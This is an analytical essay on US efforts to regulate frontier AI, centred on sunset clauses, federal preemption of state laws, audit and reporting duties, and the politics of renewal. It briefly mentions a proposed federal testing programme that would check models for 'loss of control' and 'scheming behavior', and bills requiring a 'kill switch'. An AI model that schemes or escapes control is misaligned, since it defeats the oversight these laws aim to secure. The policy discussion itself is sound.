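In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a large tax and spending bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Republican senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas agreed to shorten the ban to five years and add exceptions, but Blackburn soon abandoned the deal. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

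The proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws would have expired after ten years, and states could then have enforced their laws again. But it imposed no federal duties on AI companies, so neither the states nor Congress would have had rules of this kind in force during those ten years. The proposal failed even after the period was shortened.

### Five sunset clauses in the June 2026 draft

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different exchange. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would have overridden some state laws for three years and put federal duties on frontier developers for the same period. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced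 AI.

Title I of the draft has five sunset clauses, spread over four sections and all set for three years after enactment.

The preemption clause would have stopped any state from having or enforcing a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant everything a company does before it makes a model available, including training the model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still have applied general laws, such as fraud or negligence law, and laws about how people use a model after release. The clause would have blocked much of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require, although courts would have had to decide how much.

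The transparency section resembles SB 53. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fell on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which would have had to publish a safety framework within a year and update it. All frontier developers would have had to publish a report with each new model and tell the government about a critical safety incident within 15 days. The penalty was up to $1 million for each violation, and each day counted as a new violation. The section had two sunset clauses, one for the whole section and one for the Commerce Secretary's power to write rules under it.

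The audit section would have required large developers to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by the government, within a year and every six months after that. The auditor would have checked whether the company followed its own framework and whether the framework was good enough.

The remaining sunset clause applied to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The department already runs the centre without a statute. The draft would have given it a legal basis and put it in charge of licensing the auditors, but that legal basis would have expired after three years. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for the centre for three fiscal years, but further funding alone could not have restored its power to license auditors.

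Obernolte and Trahan set no expiry date for the draft's whistleblower protection. An employer who dismissed someone for reporting an "AI violation" would have had to reinstate the person and pay double the lost wages. But the draft defined an AI violation as a breach of federal law related to AI, so the protection would have covered much less once the transparency and audit duties ended. For example, an employee who reported that a company had ignored its own safety framework might no longer have been reporting a breach of federal law.

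The same draft would have extended the 2015 cyber act to 2035, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

### What would have happened within three years

If Congress had enacted the June draft on 1 January 2027, the Commerce Secretary would have had 60 days to establish the centre and three more months to appoint its director. The director would then have had about seven months to write the licensing rules, take public comments and license the first auditors, because developers had to hire an auditor by 1 January 2028. Audits would have followed every six months, with the fourth round beginning in July 2029 and the fifth due on 1 January 2030, the day the duty ended.

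Congress would have had little evidence for a decision on renewal. The director would have had to report each year, starting on 1 January 2028, on safety incidents, the definitions and any gaps in the centre's powers. The first report would have been due on the same day as the first audit contracts, and the third on the expiry date. Only the January 2029 report could have drawn on a year of audits and reached Congress in time.

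The reports would also have come from the office that was about to lose its powers. Texas has a separate staff review agencies before their expiry dates, but Title I assigned no one to judge whether the audits worked. The only outside study it ordered was a report on regulations that impede AI innovation, which the head of the Government Accountability Office had to deliver within a year, probably before the first audit finished.

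Title I contained no savings clause for the sections that expired. Section 109 of title 1 of the U.S. Code, a general federal law, fills part of the gap by letting the government collect penalties for violations that occurred before a temporary law ended. The Attorney General could therefore have sued in 2030 over an incident that a company hid in 2029.

Other loose ends would have remained:

- **Records.** Developers and auditors had to keep audit records for five years, but the section imposing that duty would have ended after three. They could have discarded the files before any five-year period was complete. The chemical plant programme showed how much this matters, because the agency no longer keeps its old inspection records in a usable form.
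- **Auditors' immunity.** The draft shielded licensed auditors from most lawsuits if a model they had checked caused a catastrophe. That shield was in the audit section, so it would have expired too. Section 109 preserves liabilities, not immunities, and a court would have had to decide whether an auditor was still protected if someone sued in 2031 over an audit from 2029.
- **Confidentiality.** Audit reports and information that companies gave the centre were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Those exemptions would have ended with their sections. The act's general exception for trade secrets would still have covered some of the material.

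Companies and auditors would probably have noticed these gaps in advance. An auditor unsure of its immunity after 2030 has reason to charge more or leave the market well before then.

Congress would also have needed to take care over which sections of the June draft it renewed. It has often extended a law by changing one year in the last clause, as it did with the independent counsel law in 1994. If Congress had extended the draft's transparency duties but not the Commerce Secretary's power to write rules about them, companies would have remained bound by rules that nobody could update. If it had extended the audits but not the centre, developers would have had to hire licensed auditors when no official could issue a licence.

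### The FRONTIER Act and the bills of December 2026

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a reworked bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with four other House members from both parties. It narrowed the preemption of state law after seven weeks of comments, according to a statement on Capitol Releases, a site that collects congressional press releases.

The July bill seems to have dropped the three-year dates, making both the duties and the preemption permanent. Only emergency orders would expire, after 45 or 90 days. The bill relied on deadlines and reviews instead. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including those for licensing auditors. That would remove the risk in the June draft that audits would come due before any auditor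 had a licence. The Under Secretary would also have to review the rules for safety frameworks every year.

The bill would also require a review every two years of the thresholds that decide which companies it covers, but the Under Secretary could only raise them. If developers found ways to train dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could lower the threshold to include them. Unless Congress did so, the law could lose much of its effect without expiring.

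The July bill also left out the June draft's whistleblower protections. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* pointed out that any member of the public, including an employee, could report an incident confidentially, but an employee who did so would have no new protection against dismissal. It also noted that the sponsors' summary listed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the state laws the bill would override. The commentary called overriding them "a bold bet" given that the federal replacement might not survive review.

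The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and at least one other committee, and was still pending in September, according to the legislation tracker LegiScan (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had cleared 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September.

By early December three bills had become the main proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them:

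- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards but would let the government block dangerous models. Obernolte is no longer formally a sponsor, although Trahan says they are still talking.
- The MONITOR Act, from Adam Schiff, a California Democrat in the Senate, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government standards.

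None of the three would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues do not mention an expiry date in any of them. Their complaint about timing is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force. Sponsors of these bills would have less reason to want a sunset clause. The three-year limit in the June draft reassured people who did not want Congress to override the states permanently, and a bill that leaves stronger state laws in place does not need to offer that reassurance.

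This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors of unfinished bills will have to start again.

### Dates on testing, on waivers and on the European law

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a longer time limit for mandatory AI testing. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme at the Energy Department. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days to start evaluating systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations for dangers such as loss of control and what the bill calls "scheming behavior". A developer could not release such a system without taking part.

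Unless Congress renewed it, the programme would end after seven years and testing would become voluntary again. But the bill would also make the Energy Secretary send Congress a plan for a permanent system within about a year. The senators intended the testing to supply evidence for Congress's decision, and seven years would leave time to gather it. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September 2026 the two senators were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

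Cruz's SANDBOX Act, also from September 2025, would let the White House's science office waive or change federal rules for a company testing an AI product. A waiver would last two years, and the office could renew it up to a total of ten. The whole programme would end after 12 years. When a waiver ran out, the original rule would apply again, so inaction would restore oversight. At the application stage, however, inaction would help the company, because the office could presume that an agency had no objection if it did not answer in time.

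The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a time-limited power that renews by default. For five years from August 2024, the Commission can change parts of the law, such as the list of high-risk uses of AI. Nine months before the period ends, it must report on how it has used the power. The power then continues automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects at least three months before the end. As with a sunset clause, legislators have a fixed occasion to reconsider, but they need votes to end the power rather than to extend it.

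The table shows what happens to each provision at its expiry date if nobody acts, and the last column names those who want that outcome.

| Provision | Expiry date | Default if the legislature does nothing | Who gains from inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utah AI Policy Act (in force) | 1 July 2027, moved from 1 May 2025 | Ordinary consumer protection law; no testing agreements | Businesses that prefer not to disclose |
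| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 (enacted) | None apparent | The laws continue | Supporters of the laws |
| Ten-year moratorium (removed in 2025) | 10 years after enactment | States can enforce their AI laws again | States |
| June draft: transparency and audits | 3 years after enactment | No federal duties of this kind | Frontier developers, unless state laws return |
| June draft: testing centre | 3 years after enactment | The Commerce Department decides whether to run one | The administration |
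| June draft: preemption | 3 years after enactment | States can regulate AI development again | States |
| June draft: whistleblower protection | None | The protection continues | Employees |
| July FRONTIER Act: duties and preemption | Apparently none | Both continue | Supporters of the duties; opponents of state laws |
| July FRONTIER Act: emergency orders | 45 or 90 days | The restriction ends | The developer concerned |
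| Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme | 7 years after enactment | Voluntary testing | Developers |
| SANDBOX Act waivers | 2 years each, renewable to 10; programme ends after 12 | The waived rules apply again | Supporters of the waived rules |
| EU AI Act: Commission's power to amend | August 2029 | The power continues for 5 more years | The Commission |

### Why ending duties and ending preemption have opposite effects

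An AI company has to do less when a reporting or audit duty expires, but it may have to do more when preemption expires, because state laws that Congress had blocked apply again. Inaction in Congress therefore helps the company in the first case and its critics in the second.

The June draft ended the federal audits and the preemption of state laws on the same day. A developer who blocked renewal in 2030 to escape the federal audits would have faced the laws of California, New York and Illinois again, including Illinois's own audits, and perhaps newer laws elsewhere. Supporters of regulation would have lost the federal audits but recovered the state laws. Neither side would have had a clear reason to prefer expiry, which is unusual among laws with sunset clauses since 1978. By contrast, opponents of the independent counsel law knew that its expiry would leave them with an arrangement they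 liked better.

The state laws would probably have taken effect again without a new vote. In *Butler v. Goreley* (1892), the Supreme Court held that a federal bankruptcy act had only suspended a Massachusetts insolvency law, which revived when Congress repealed the federal act. But a revived law would have been less useful than one that had stayed in force. During the three years, states could not have updated their rules for a fast-changing industry, and the officials who ran them might have moved to other work. A state could also have repealed its law in the meantime.

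**If only the duties end,** there would be no federal or state rules aimed at how companies develop AI models, though general laws and lawsuits would remain. The June draft partly compensated states for losing their own laws by letting their attorneys general receive incident reports and sue companies under the federal rules, but those powers would also have ended with the duties. The result would resemble the ten-year moratorium that 99 senators voted to remove, except that it might have no end date.

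Federal preemption could outlast the federal duties without Congress openly choosing that result. Because each part of the June draft had its own sunset clause, a late-night spending bill could have extended the preemption and let the audits lapse. A court could also strike down the duties and leave the preemption standing. Under a bill like the July one, officials could raise the thresholds until the duties covered few companies. If the preemption did not shrink at the same time, neither federal nor state regulators would oversee the remaining developers on these matters. The June draft had some of this problem from the start, because its preemption covered the development of any AI model, while its duties applied only to models above the computing threshold and to companies above a revenue threshold.

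**If only the preemption ends,** developers must still follow the federal rules, along with any state rules, and they lose the national uniformity that preemption gave them. Congress would have to pass a new law to restore preemption. The three bills of December 2026 would put developers in roughly this position from the start, by making federal law a minimum that states could exceed.

The June draft gave the preemption and the federal duties the same expiry date but did not tie them together. One more sentence could have ended the preemption automatically whenever the duties stopped applying, whether because Congress let them lapse, a court struck them down or officials suspended them. Congress could then have extended the preemption without the duties only by voting to remove that sentence.

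## Whether the forces of 1999 would act on AI oversight laws

Even if a bill ties preemption to federal duties, Congress still needs the votes to renew them. The earlier deadlines suggest who might vote for renewal and who might prefer that Congress do nothing.

| Law and deadline | Who wanted renewal | Who gained from inaction | Cause of the lapse | What applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
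| Independent counsel law, 1992 | Democratic majorities in both chambers | The Bush administration | A Republican filibuster, backed by a veto threat | Prosecutors chosen by the Attorney General, until Congress revived the law in 1994 |
| Independent counsel law, 1999 | A few senators, who wanted a rewritten version | The Justice Department and high officials | Hardly anyone defended the existing text, and no renewal bill reached a vote | The special counsel rules |
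| Section 215 business records power, 2020 | Majorities in both chambers | Critics of surveillance | The chambers passed different texts, and the president threatened a veto | Subpoenas, and the old power for existing investigations |
| Chemical plant rules, 2023 | Nearly the whole House, the agency and many regulated companies | Plants that preferred to spend less on security | One senator's objection on the eve of the deadline | A voluntary advice service |
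| Cyber threat sharing act, 2025 | Members of both parties and industry groups | Nobody directly, though one senator gained bargaining power | A committee chairman's unrelated demand, then a government shutdown | Sharing without legal protection, then short-term extensions |
| Section 702 surveillance, 2026 | The intelligence agencies and most members | Critics who want a warrant requirement | A dispute over who would run the intelligence agencies | Existing court orders, valid until March 2027 |
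| Texas Medical Board, 2017 | Nearly every legislator | The lieutenant governor, as a bargainer | None, because a special session renewed it in time | The board continued |

Of the six lapses, only the one in 1999 followed a collapse in support for the law. Before the others, most members of Congress favoured some version of the law, but a president, a Senate minority or a single senator blocked renewal, or members were fighting about something else. Supporters of an AI law therefore could not count on its popularity to get it renewed.

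Whether Congress revived a lapsed law depended partly on who suffered from the lapse. Companies lost legal protection when the cyber act lapsed, and Congress restored it within weeks. The lapse of the chemical rules mainly raised the risk of an attack that may never come, and Congress has not revived them in more than three years. AI reporting and audit rules are closer to the chemical rules, because people might not notice the harm from a lapse until after an accident.

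### Party conflict over rules that bind companies

By 1999 independent counsels had investigated officials of both parties, so members of Congress who voted to renew the act risked exposing a colleague to the next investigation. A vote to renew AI rules doesn't carry that risk, because the rules bind companies.

The parties also do not divide neatly over AI. The Trump administration opposes most state regulation. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank study of frontier AI rules, describes a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to challenge state laws, and a March 2026 White House request for a light national law that would override them. But nearly every Republican senator voted in 2025 to remove the ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and the Republican Josh Hawley wants mandatory testing.

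The administration itself wavered in April 2026, after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, but its June order made participation voluntary.

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, went further than most state legislators in September 2026, when he planned to seek the Senate's unanimous consent for a bill requiring AI companies to have a "kill switch", which the companies themselves would control. *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he thought passing an AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably in the weeks after them. The kill switch had been one of the most disputed parts of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor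 Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and CSIS found that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York all left it out.

Party conflict could still end an AI law if members distrust the person who would administer it. In 2026, Democrats who had always supported Section 702 refused to renew it for Bill Pulte. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the head of any agency that licenses or punishes AI companies, so each renewal would partly be a vote on the president.

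That concern is strongest for licensing, or any other power to block a model, because officials could use it to favour one company over another. They already have some power of this kind. On 12 June 2026 the government used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. If officials used such powers against several companies under presidents of both parties, complaints could build up much as they did against the independent counsel law. Duties to publish a safety framework or report an incident give officials far less power to misuse, so party conflict threatens them less.

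### What companies would want at renewal

Company lobbying is a more serious threat to reporting and audit rules. *Legislating for the Future* (Gould and Van Loo, 2025) examines how Congress regulates harms that may come years later, with financial crises as its main case and AI as another. The cost of preventing a crisis falls on a small number of large firms, which have a strong incentive to organise, while the public benefits but may never know which crisis it avoided. Congress tends to act after a disaster and relax the rules as memories fade.

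Their examples show how quickly that can happen:

- **Sarbanes-Oxley Act.** Congress tightened the rules on company accounts in 2002. Ten years later it exempted some companies from the requirements on internal controls, after a campaign in which lobbyists for the change outnumbered opponents by more than three to one.
- **Dodd-Frank Act.** In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Eight years later, after heavy lobbying by midsized banks, it loosened the rules for all but the very largest. Some Democrats joined the Republican majority.

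Neither change needed an expiry date. But the companies had to win votes in both chambers, and in 2018 the largest banks stayed under the strict rules. If those rules had been about to expire, the banks could have ended all of them by blocking one renewal bill.

There are few frontier developers, so they can organise easily, and state bills provide some evidence of which rules meet resistance. SB 1047, which would have put duties on suppliers of computing power as well as on developers, met significant industry pushback before the veto. New York's legislators dropped mandatory outside evaluations from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage, while Illinois kept one.

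By contrast, every framework CSIS compared, including one Anthropic proposed to legislators, requires developers to assess risks, reduce them and publish a safety framework. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 20 AI companies made similar commitments voluntarily. CSIS suggests that companies want flexibility more than weak safety measures. This would explain why they accept a duty to publish their own rules but resist having an outsider judge them.

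Congress would probably not renew every part of a package with several sunset clauses. If it renewed only the parts that companies accept, reporting would continue, audits would lapse, and the remaining law would mostly require what companies already do.

Companies sometimes want a law renewed. Chemical firms had already paid for their fences and alarms and did not want to compete with new firms that had not. Gould and Van Loo also note that one type of firm may support a mandate that gives it an advantage over another. A developer with an established audit programme might want its rivals to keep paying for one too. Preemption of state laws would give companies another reason to support renewal, and it would be their strongest reason if states had passed stricter laws in the meantime.

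But company support can change before a law expires. In 2023 OpenAI advocated licensing the most powerful models. Three years later, the same length of time as the June 2026 draft's term, no federal licensing law existed and the administration was arguing for deregulation. More developers will also pass the $500 million revenue threshold for the draft's heaviest duties as they grow, and firms just above it may lobby as the midsized banks did.

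Groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft even when it was new, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, which also called it the best chance yet for significant federal action. At renewal, its opponents would only have to let it lapse.

### How long a law with an expiry date might last

*After Enactment* (Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell, 2010) followed every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003. It found that Congress often ended or restructured programmes, and was most likely to do so when its party make-up differed greatly from that of the Congress that created them.

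The independent counsel law only partly fits this finding. A Democratic Congress renewed it in 1994 and a Republican one let it expire in 1999. But in 1992 the law lapsed because of the filibuster and the veto threat, even though Democrats controlled both chambers, as they had at the previous renewal.

Spending programmes also have an advantage that AI duties lack. Gould and Van Loo point out that spending creates a defined group of recipients who will defend it and spreads the cost across all taxpayers. A regulation instead puts the burden on a defined group and spreads the benefits across the public. The survival of spending programmes may therefore overstate the chance that audits will survive.

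As an illustration, suppose that a law is needed for 12 years, that Congress has the same chance of renewing it at every deadline, and that one missed deadline ends it for good. A three-year law needs renewal after years 3, 6 and 9. A five-year law needs it after years 5 and 10, and a seven-year law, like the proposed Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme, needs it once. The law's chance of lasting all 12 years is the chance of one renewal raised to the power of the number of deadlines.

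| Chance of renewal at each deadline | Three-year law | Five-year law | Seven-year law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 81% | 90% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |

The 50 per cent figure comes from the independent counsel law, which Congress renewed by its 1983 and 1988 deadlines but let lapse in 1992 and 1999. Four deadlines are too few to estimate the odds of on-time renewal for that law, let alone for an AI law.

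Short-term extensions lower a law's odds of survival because each one creates another deadline. If Congress twice gave a three-year law an extension of a few months, the law would face five deadlines within 12 years, and a 90 per cent chance of renewal at each would give it a 59 per cent chance of lasting that long.

Renewals are correlated, although the table treats them as independent. Members who have voted for a law once will usually vote for it again. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that the votes of members who arrived after the law passed are also predictable, from how their colleagues voted in the past. The policy that would take effect if the law expired may also stay the same from one deadline to the next. A law that survives its first deadline is therefore more likely than average to survive the next.

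Differences between laws can have a large effect on how many survive several deadlines. Suppose half of all laws with expiry dates have a 90 per cent chance of renewal at every deadline and the other half have a 10 per cent chance. The average chance at the first deadline is 50 per cent, but about 36 per cent of the laws pass three deadlines, compared with 12.5 per cent if every law had a 50 per cent chance each time. Most of the laws that pass the first deadline are those with a 90 per cent chance, so the average chance at the second is 82 per cent.

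Each renewal of a law can also make the next one harder. The independent counsel law gained enemies with each investigation, and opposition in the House grew at every renewal vote. Its two easy renewals in the 1980s were a poor guide to its prospects in the 1990s. Opposition to an AI audit law might grow in the same way if each round of audits left some companies with complaints, or shrink if auditors and developers got used to each other.

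The length of the term also matters. A three-year law passed in early 2027 would face its first deadline after one round of federal elections (2028). A five-year law would face its first after two, giving the party make-up of Congress more time to change. If the finding in *After Enactment* applies, each renewal of the five-year law would be somewhat harder, but the law would still match the three-year law's 73 per cent as long as its chance of renewal at each deadline stayed above about 85 per cent.

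Congress can revive an expired law, as it did with the Independent Counsel Act in 1994. But that revival followed a change of president, and the chemical rules have not returned under either party.

### What a lapse would do to records, auditors and testing staff

Little working knowledge was lost when the independent counsel law expired, because each counsel had set up a temporary office. An AI regulator would lose more knowledge if its law expired.

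If a federal reporting duty ended in 2030, the government would keep the incident reports companies had already filed but receive no new ones. An official who wanted to know whether serious incidents had become more common since 2029 would have no new federal reports to compare with the old ones. California's and New York's reports could fill the gap only if federal preemption had not interrupted them as well. Congress could limit this loss fairly easily by requiring an AI office to send its incident reports and audit files to the National Archives, as it required independent counsels to do with their records, under the same confidentiality rules.

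Licensed auditors would be harder to keep. An auditor of frontier models has few possible clients, and they would buy most of its services because the law required it. Its specialists could easily find other work in the industry, and many would probably leave before the expiry date if renewal looked doubtful. They could not pass on what they had learned about a company's systems to a successor, because it would be confidential. Illinois's audit requirement has no expiry date, so it would maintain some demand unless preemption had suspended it.

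Government testing of AI models could continue after an oversight law expired. CSIS reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. These agreements are voluntary and do not need an act of Congress. But either side could end them, and a company with a worrying model would have the most reason to do so.

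The chemical inspectors kept their jobs when the law expired, but most of them lost their jobs two years later, when the administration cut the workforce. An AI testing office with no statutory duties would be similarly exposed to cuts, and Congress could not quickly restore its expertise by passing a new law.

### The case for expiry dates on AI rules

Gersen makes the strongest scholarly case for temporary laws on newly recognised risks, concluding that they should be the normal choice. People tend to overestimate a danger they have just seen in the news, and legislators may have to respond before anyone understands it. An expiry date lets them act at once and decide again when they know more.

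Time limits on legislation are an old idea. The US Constitution allows Congress to fund an army for at most two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton defended the limit, arguing that it would force legislators to debate the army's size openly and give opponents a regular chance to warn the public. In the First Congress, Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts supported an expiry date on import duties because, without one, the president or a single chamber could block repeal.

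The argument about uncertainty applies well to AI. Licensing and the kill switch dominated the debate in 2023 and 2024 but had mostly disappeared from state legislation by 2026. Legislators still disagree about basic design. CSIS found that American bills generally cover only models above a high threshold of computing power. The European Union sets a lower threshold and can also designate individual models below it. New York wants incident reports within 72 hours, while California's deadline depends on how serious the incident is. Nobody yet has much evidence about which rules work better.

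Sofia Ranchordás, a legal scholar, argues in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) that temporary rules suit fields with fast innovation. She distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental laws, which change the rules for a limited group for a limited time and end with an evaluation. Utah's testing agreements are close to her experimental model, because the state can compare companies with agreements to those without. A national audit duty that ends after three years offers no such comparison.

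Gerry's argument is strongest for powers that a president controls. If Congress gave officials permanent authority to block AI models, a president who liked that authority could veto any bill to remove it. With an expiry date, either chamber could end the authority by refusing to renew it. Duties that bind companies don't raise a comparable problem, since a president has no special reason to protect them.

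### The case against them

Gersen's argument assumes that legislators are more likely to overreact to a new risk than to underreact. Kysar (2011) disputes this in *Lasting Legislation*, citing other findings from psychology. People accept evidence that supports what they already believe and discount the rest, so mixed evidence tends to deepen a disagreement instead of settling it. They also dislike giving up what they have, and they weigh a loss today more heavily than an equal one later. Legislators spent decades fighting over lead, asbestos and cigarettes after those products had become part of ordinary life. On this view, legislators usually regulate too little and too late, and an expiry date gives them another chance to do so.

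The record of AI legislation gives some support to both sides. Legislators proposed strict rules soon after ChatGPT appeared, as Gersen would expect. But the strictest bills failed, and the laws that passed mostly require what companies were already doing, so overreaction seems the smaller danger for now.

Kysar also argues that repeated deadlines help lawmakers extract campaign contributions. Letting a law lapse is easier than repealing it, so the threat of expiry is more effective than the threat of repeal. She quotes a member of Congress who was asked why a group of temporary tax breaks could not be permanent and replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" A lobbyist told a reporter in 1995 that each short extension made a client grateful enough to pay for another year.

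Tax breaks differ from audits because the companies that receive them want them renewed. If companies wanted an audit duty to end, they would spend money to stop its renewal, and its supporters would mostly be public interest groups with less money. Preemption would work more like a tax break. Companies would ask for more of it before every deadline, which would suit both the lobbyists and the members of Congress who receive the donations.

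Renewal deadlines also take committees' time from other work. In a 1992 study that Kysar cites, 56 per cent of congressional committee chairs said expiring laws significantly constrained their agendas. The same few committees would have to renew an existing AI law and write any new one, so work on a neglected danger might wait while members argued about the old law.

An expiry date may even distort the evidence it is meant to produce. Kysar reports the argument that firms respond weakly to a temporary environmental rule if compliance requires costly changes and they doubt the rule will be renewed. An AI developer that expected audits to stop in 2030 might hire consultants to help it pass them instead of changing its own procedures. Congress could then wrongly conclude that audits do not change what companies do.

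Kysar's alternative is to pass lasting laws and amend them when they become outdated. Her example is a US travel ban on foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed in 2008 after scientists agreed that such travel posed little risk. A 15-year delay like that would make an AI rule useless. But Congress can quickly repeal a hated law that has no expiry date. Gersen notes that it passed a bankruptcy act of this kind in 1841 and repealed it in 1843.

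Kysar accepts that her objections are weaker for emergencies and experiments. The two scholars therefore disagree less about AI than about legislation in general, and the case for an expiry date depends largely on which parts of an AI law are experimental. Computing thresholds and technical definitions will certainly become outdated, but a company's duty to tell the government about a serious accident probably will not. An expiry date on the whole law would force a review of the outdated parts, but it would also risk losing provisions that are still needed.

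### What drafting can change

Some drafting remedies would have prevented particular lapses, and others would only have softened them.

Any AI law with an expiry date should include a savings clause. The clause should cover unfinished investigations, as well as the records, confidentiality and auditors' immunity that the June draft left unprotected. It also needs an end date, or a court that will enforce one, to avoid another case like David Barrett's. But a savings clause cannot apply a duty to conduct after the law expires, and it may make renewal less urgent, as it did with Section 702 in 2026.

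An automatic short extension would do more. Congress could provide that, if either chamber has not voted on renewal by the expiry date, the law continues once for a further 18 months. That would have kept the chemical inspectors at work in 2023 and given the Senate time to go through cloture. The drawback is that in 1999 it would have prolonged a law that almost nobody defended. Opponents would also object that the law had outlasted the expiry date they agreed to.

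Gould and Van Loo propose a broader version, in which provisions start, change or stop when a stated condition occurs. Legislators who disagree about what AI will do might still agree on what should happen if, for example, unemployment passes a certain level. The wording of these provisions matters. The Dodd-Frank Act only told regulators to "seek to" make banks hold more capital in good times, and the resulting rules did not guarantee it. Gould and Van Loo would have used a formula instead. For AI audits, Congress could let the duty expire only after an independent evaluator had delivered a report, so that a late report would prolong the law. Gould and Van Loo concede that a badly chosen trigger can lead to too much or too little regulation, but a fixed expiry date can do the same.

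Required evaluations would fill the gap that the June draft left. The evaluator should be a body that neither runs the programme nor loses its own powers when the programme ends, such as the Government Accountability Office. Congress might also set up one permanent body to review many laws. The National Taxpayers Union's *Reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs* supports a bill for a bipartisan commission that would recommend whether to keep, reorganise or end federal agencies.

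Time matters as much as independence in an evaluation. On the June draft's timetable, a five-year term would have given Congress three useful annual reports before the deadline instead of one. Even a good evaluation does not guarantee the votes for renewal. The Independent Counsel Act expired in 1999 despite five days of careful Senate hearings, and the Texas legislature nearly let the Medical Board close after reviewers had finished their work on it.

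A guaranteed vote deals with the obstacle that stopped the chemical bill. Congress can write a procedure into a law that sends a renewal bill to the floor by a set date, limits debate and lets a simple majority pass it. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 uses a similar procedure for resolutions that cancel new regulations. *Dynamic Legislation* (Kysar, 2019) describes devices Congress has developed to overcome gridlock, including procedures that remove the threat of a filibuster.

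Such a vote would almost certainly have renewed the chemical rules, and probably the cyber act. It would have sent the independent counsel bill to President Bush in 1992, who had promised to veto it, and it would have forced senators to vote openly in 1999. But the president can still refuse to sign, and each chamber controls its own rules. Kysar stresses in an earlier article that Congress can waive or ignore the procedures it sets for itself, because nobody outside Congress enforces them.

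If a law's duties and its preemption of state laws expired on the same date, companies would have a reason to want renewal, but only if strict state laws would take effect again at expiry. Matching dates would not help the three bills of December 2026, which leave stronger state laws in place. This makes the bills fairer to the states but removes companies' main reason to defend them, so permanence would matter more for those bills than it did for the June draft.

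Review clauses avoid the renewal problem. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act required the European Commission to check the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year, and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. The law stays in force even if a report is late. However, legislators may ignore the reports, leaving an outdated rule in force until there are enough votes to change it.

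Letting officials update the rules between reviews would reduce that drawback, provided they could not use this power to weaken the law. Gould and Van Loo recommend minimum standards that an agency can tighten but never loosen. The July 2026 FRONTIER Act would have done the opposite, letting officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. Reversing that rule would protect the audits from gradual weakening, with no need for an expiry date.

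Supporters may still have to accept an expiry date to get a bill passed. They could apply it to any preemption of state law and to powers that officials might abuse, such as blocking a model, while making the reporting and audit duties permanent, with regular review. Companies would resist this because preemption, which they most want to keep, would expire while the duties they most want to end would remain. If the duties also had to expire, a term of at least five years, an outside evaluation and a guaranteed vote would do more to secure renewal than a savings clause.
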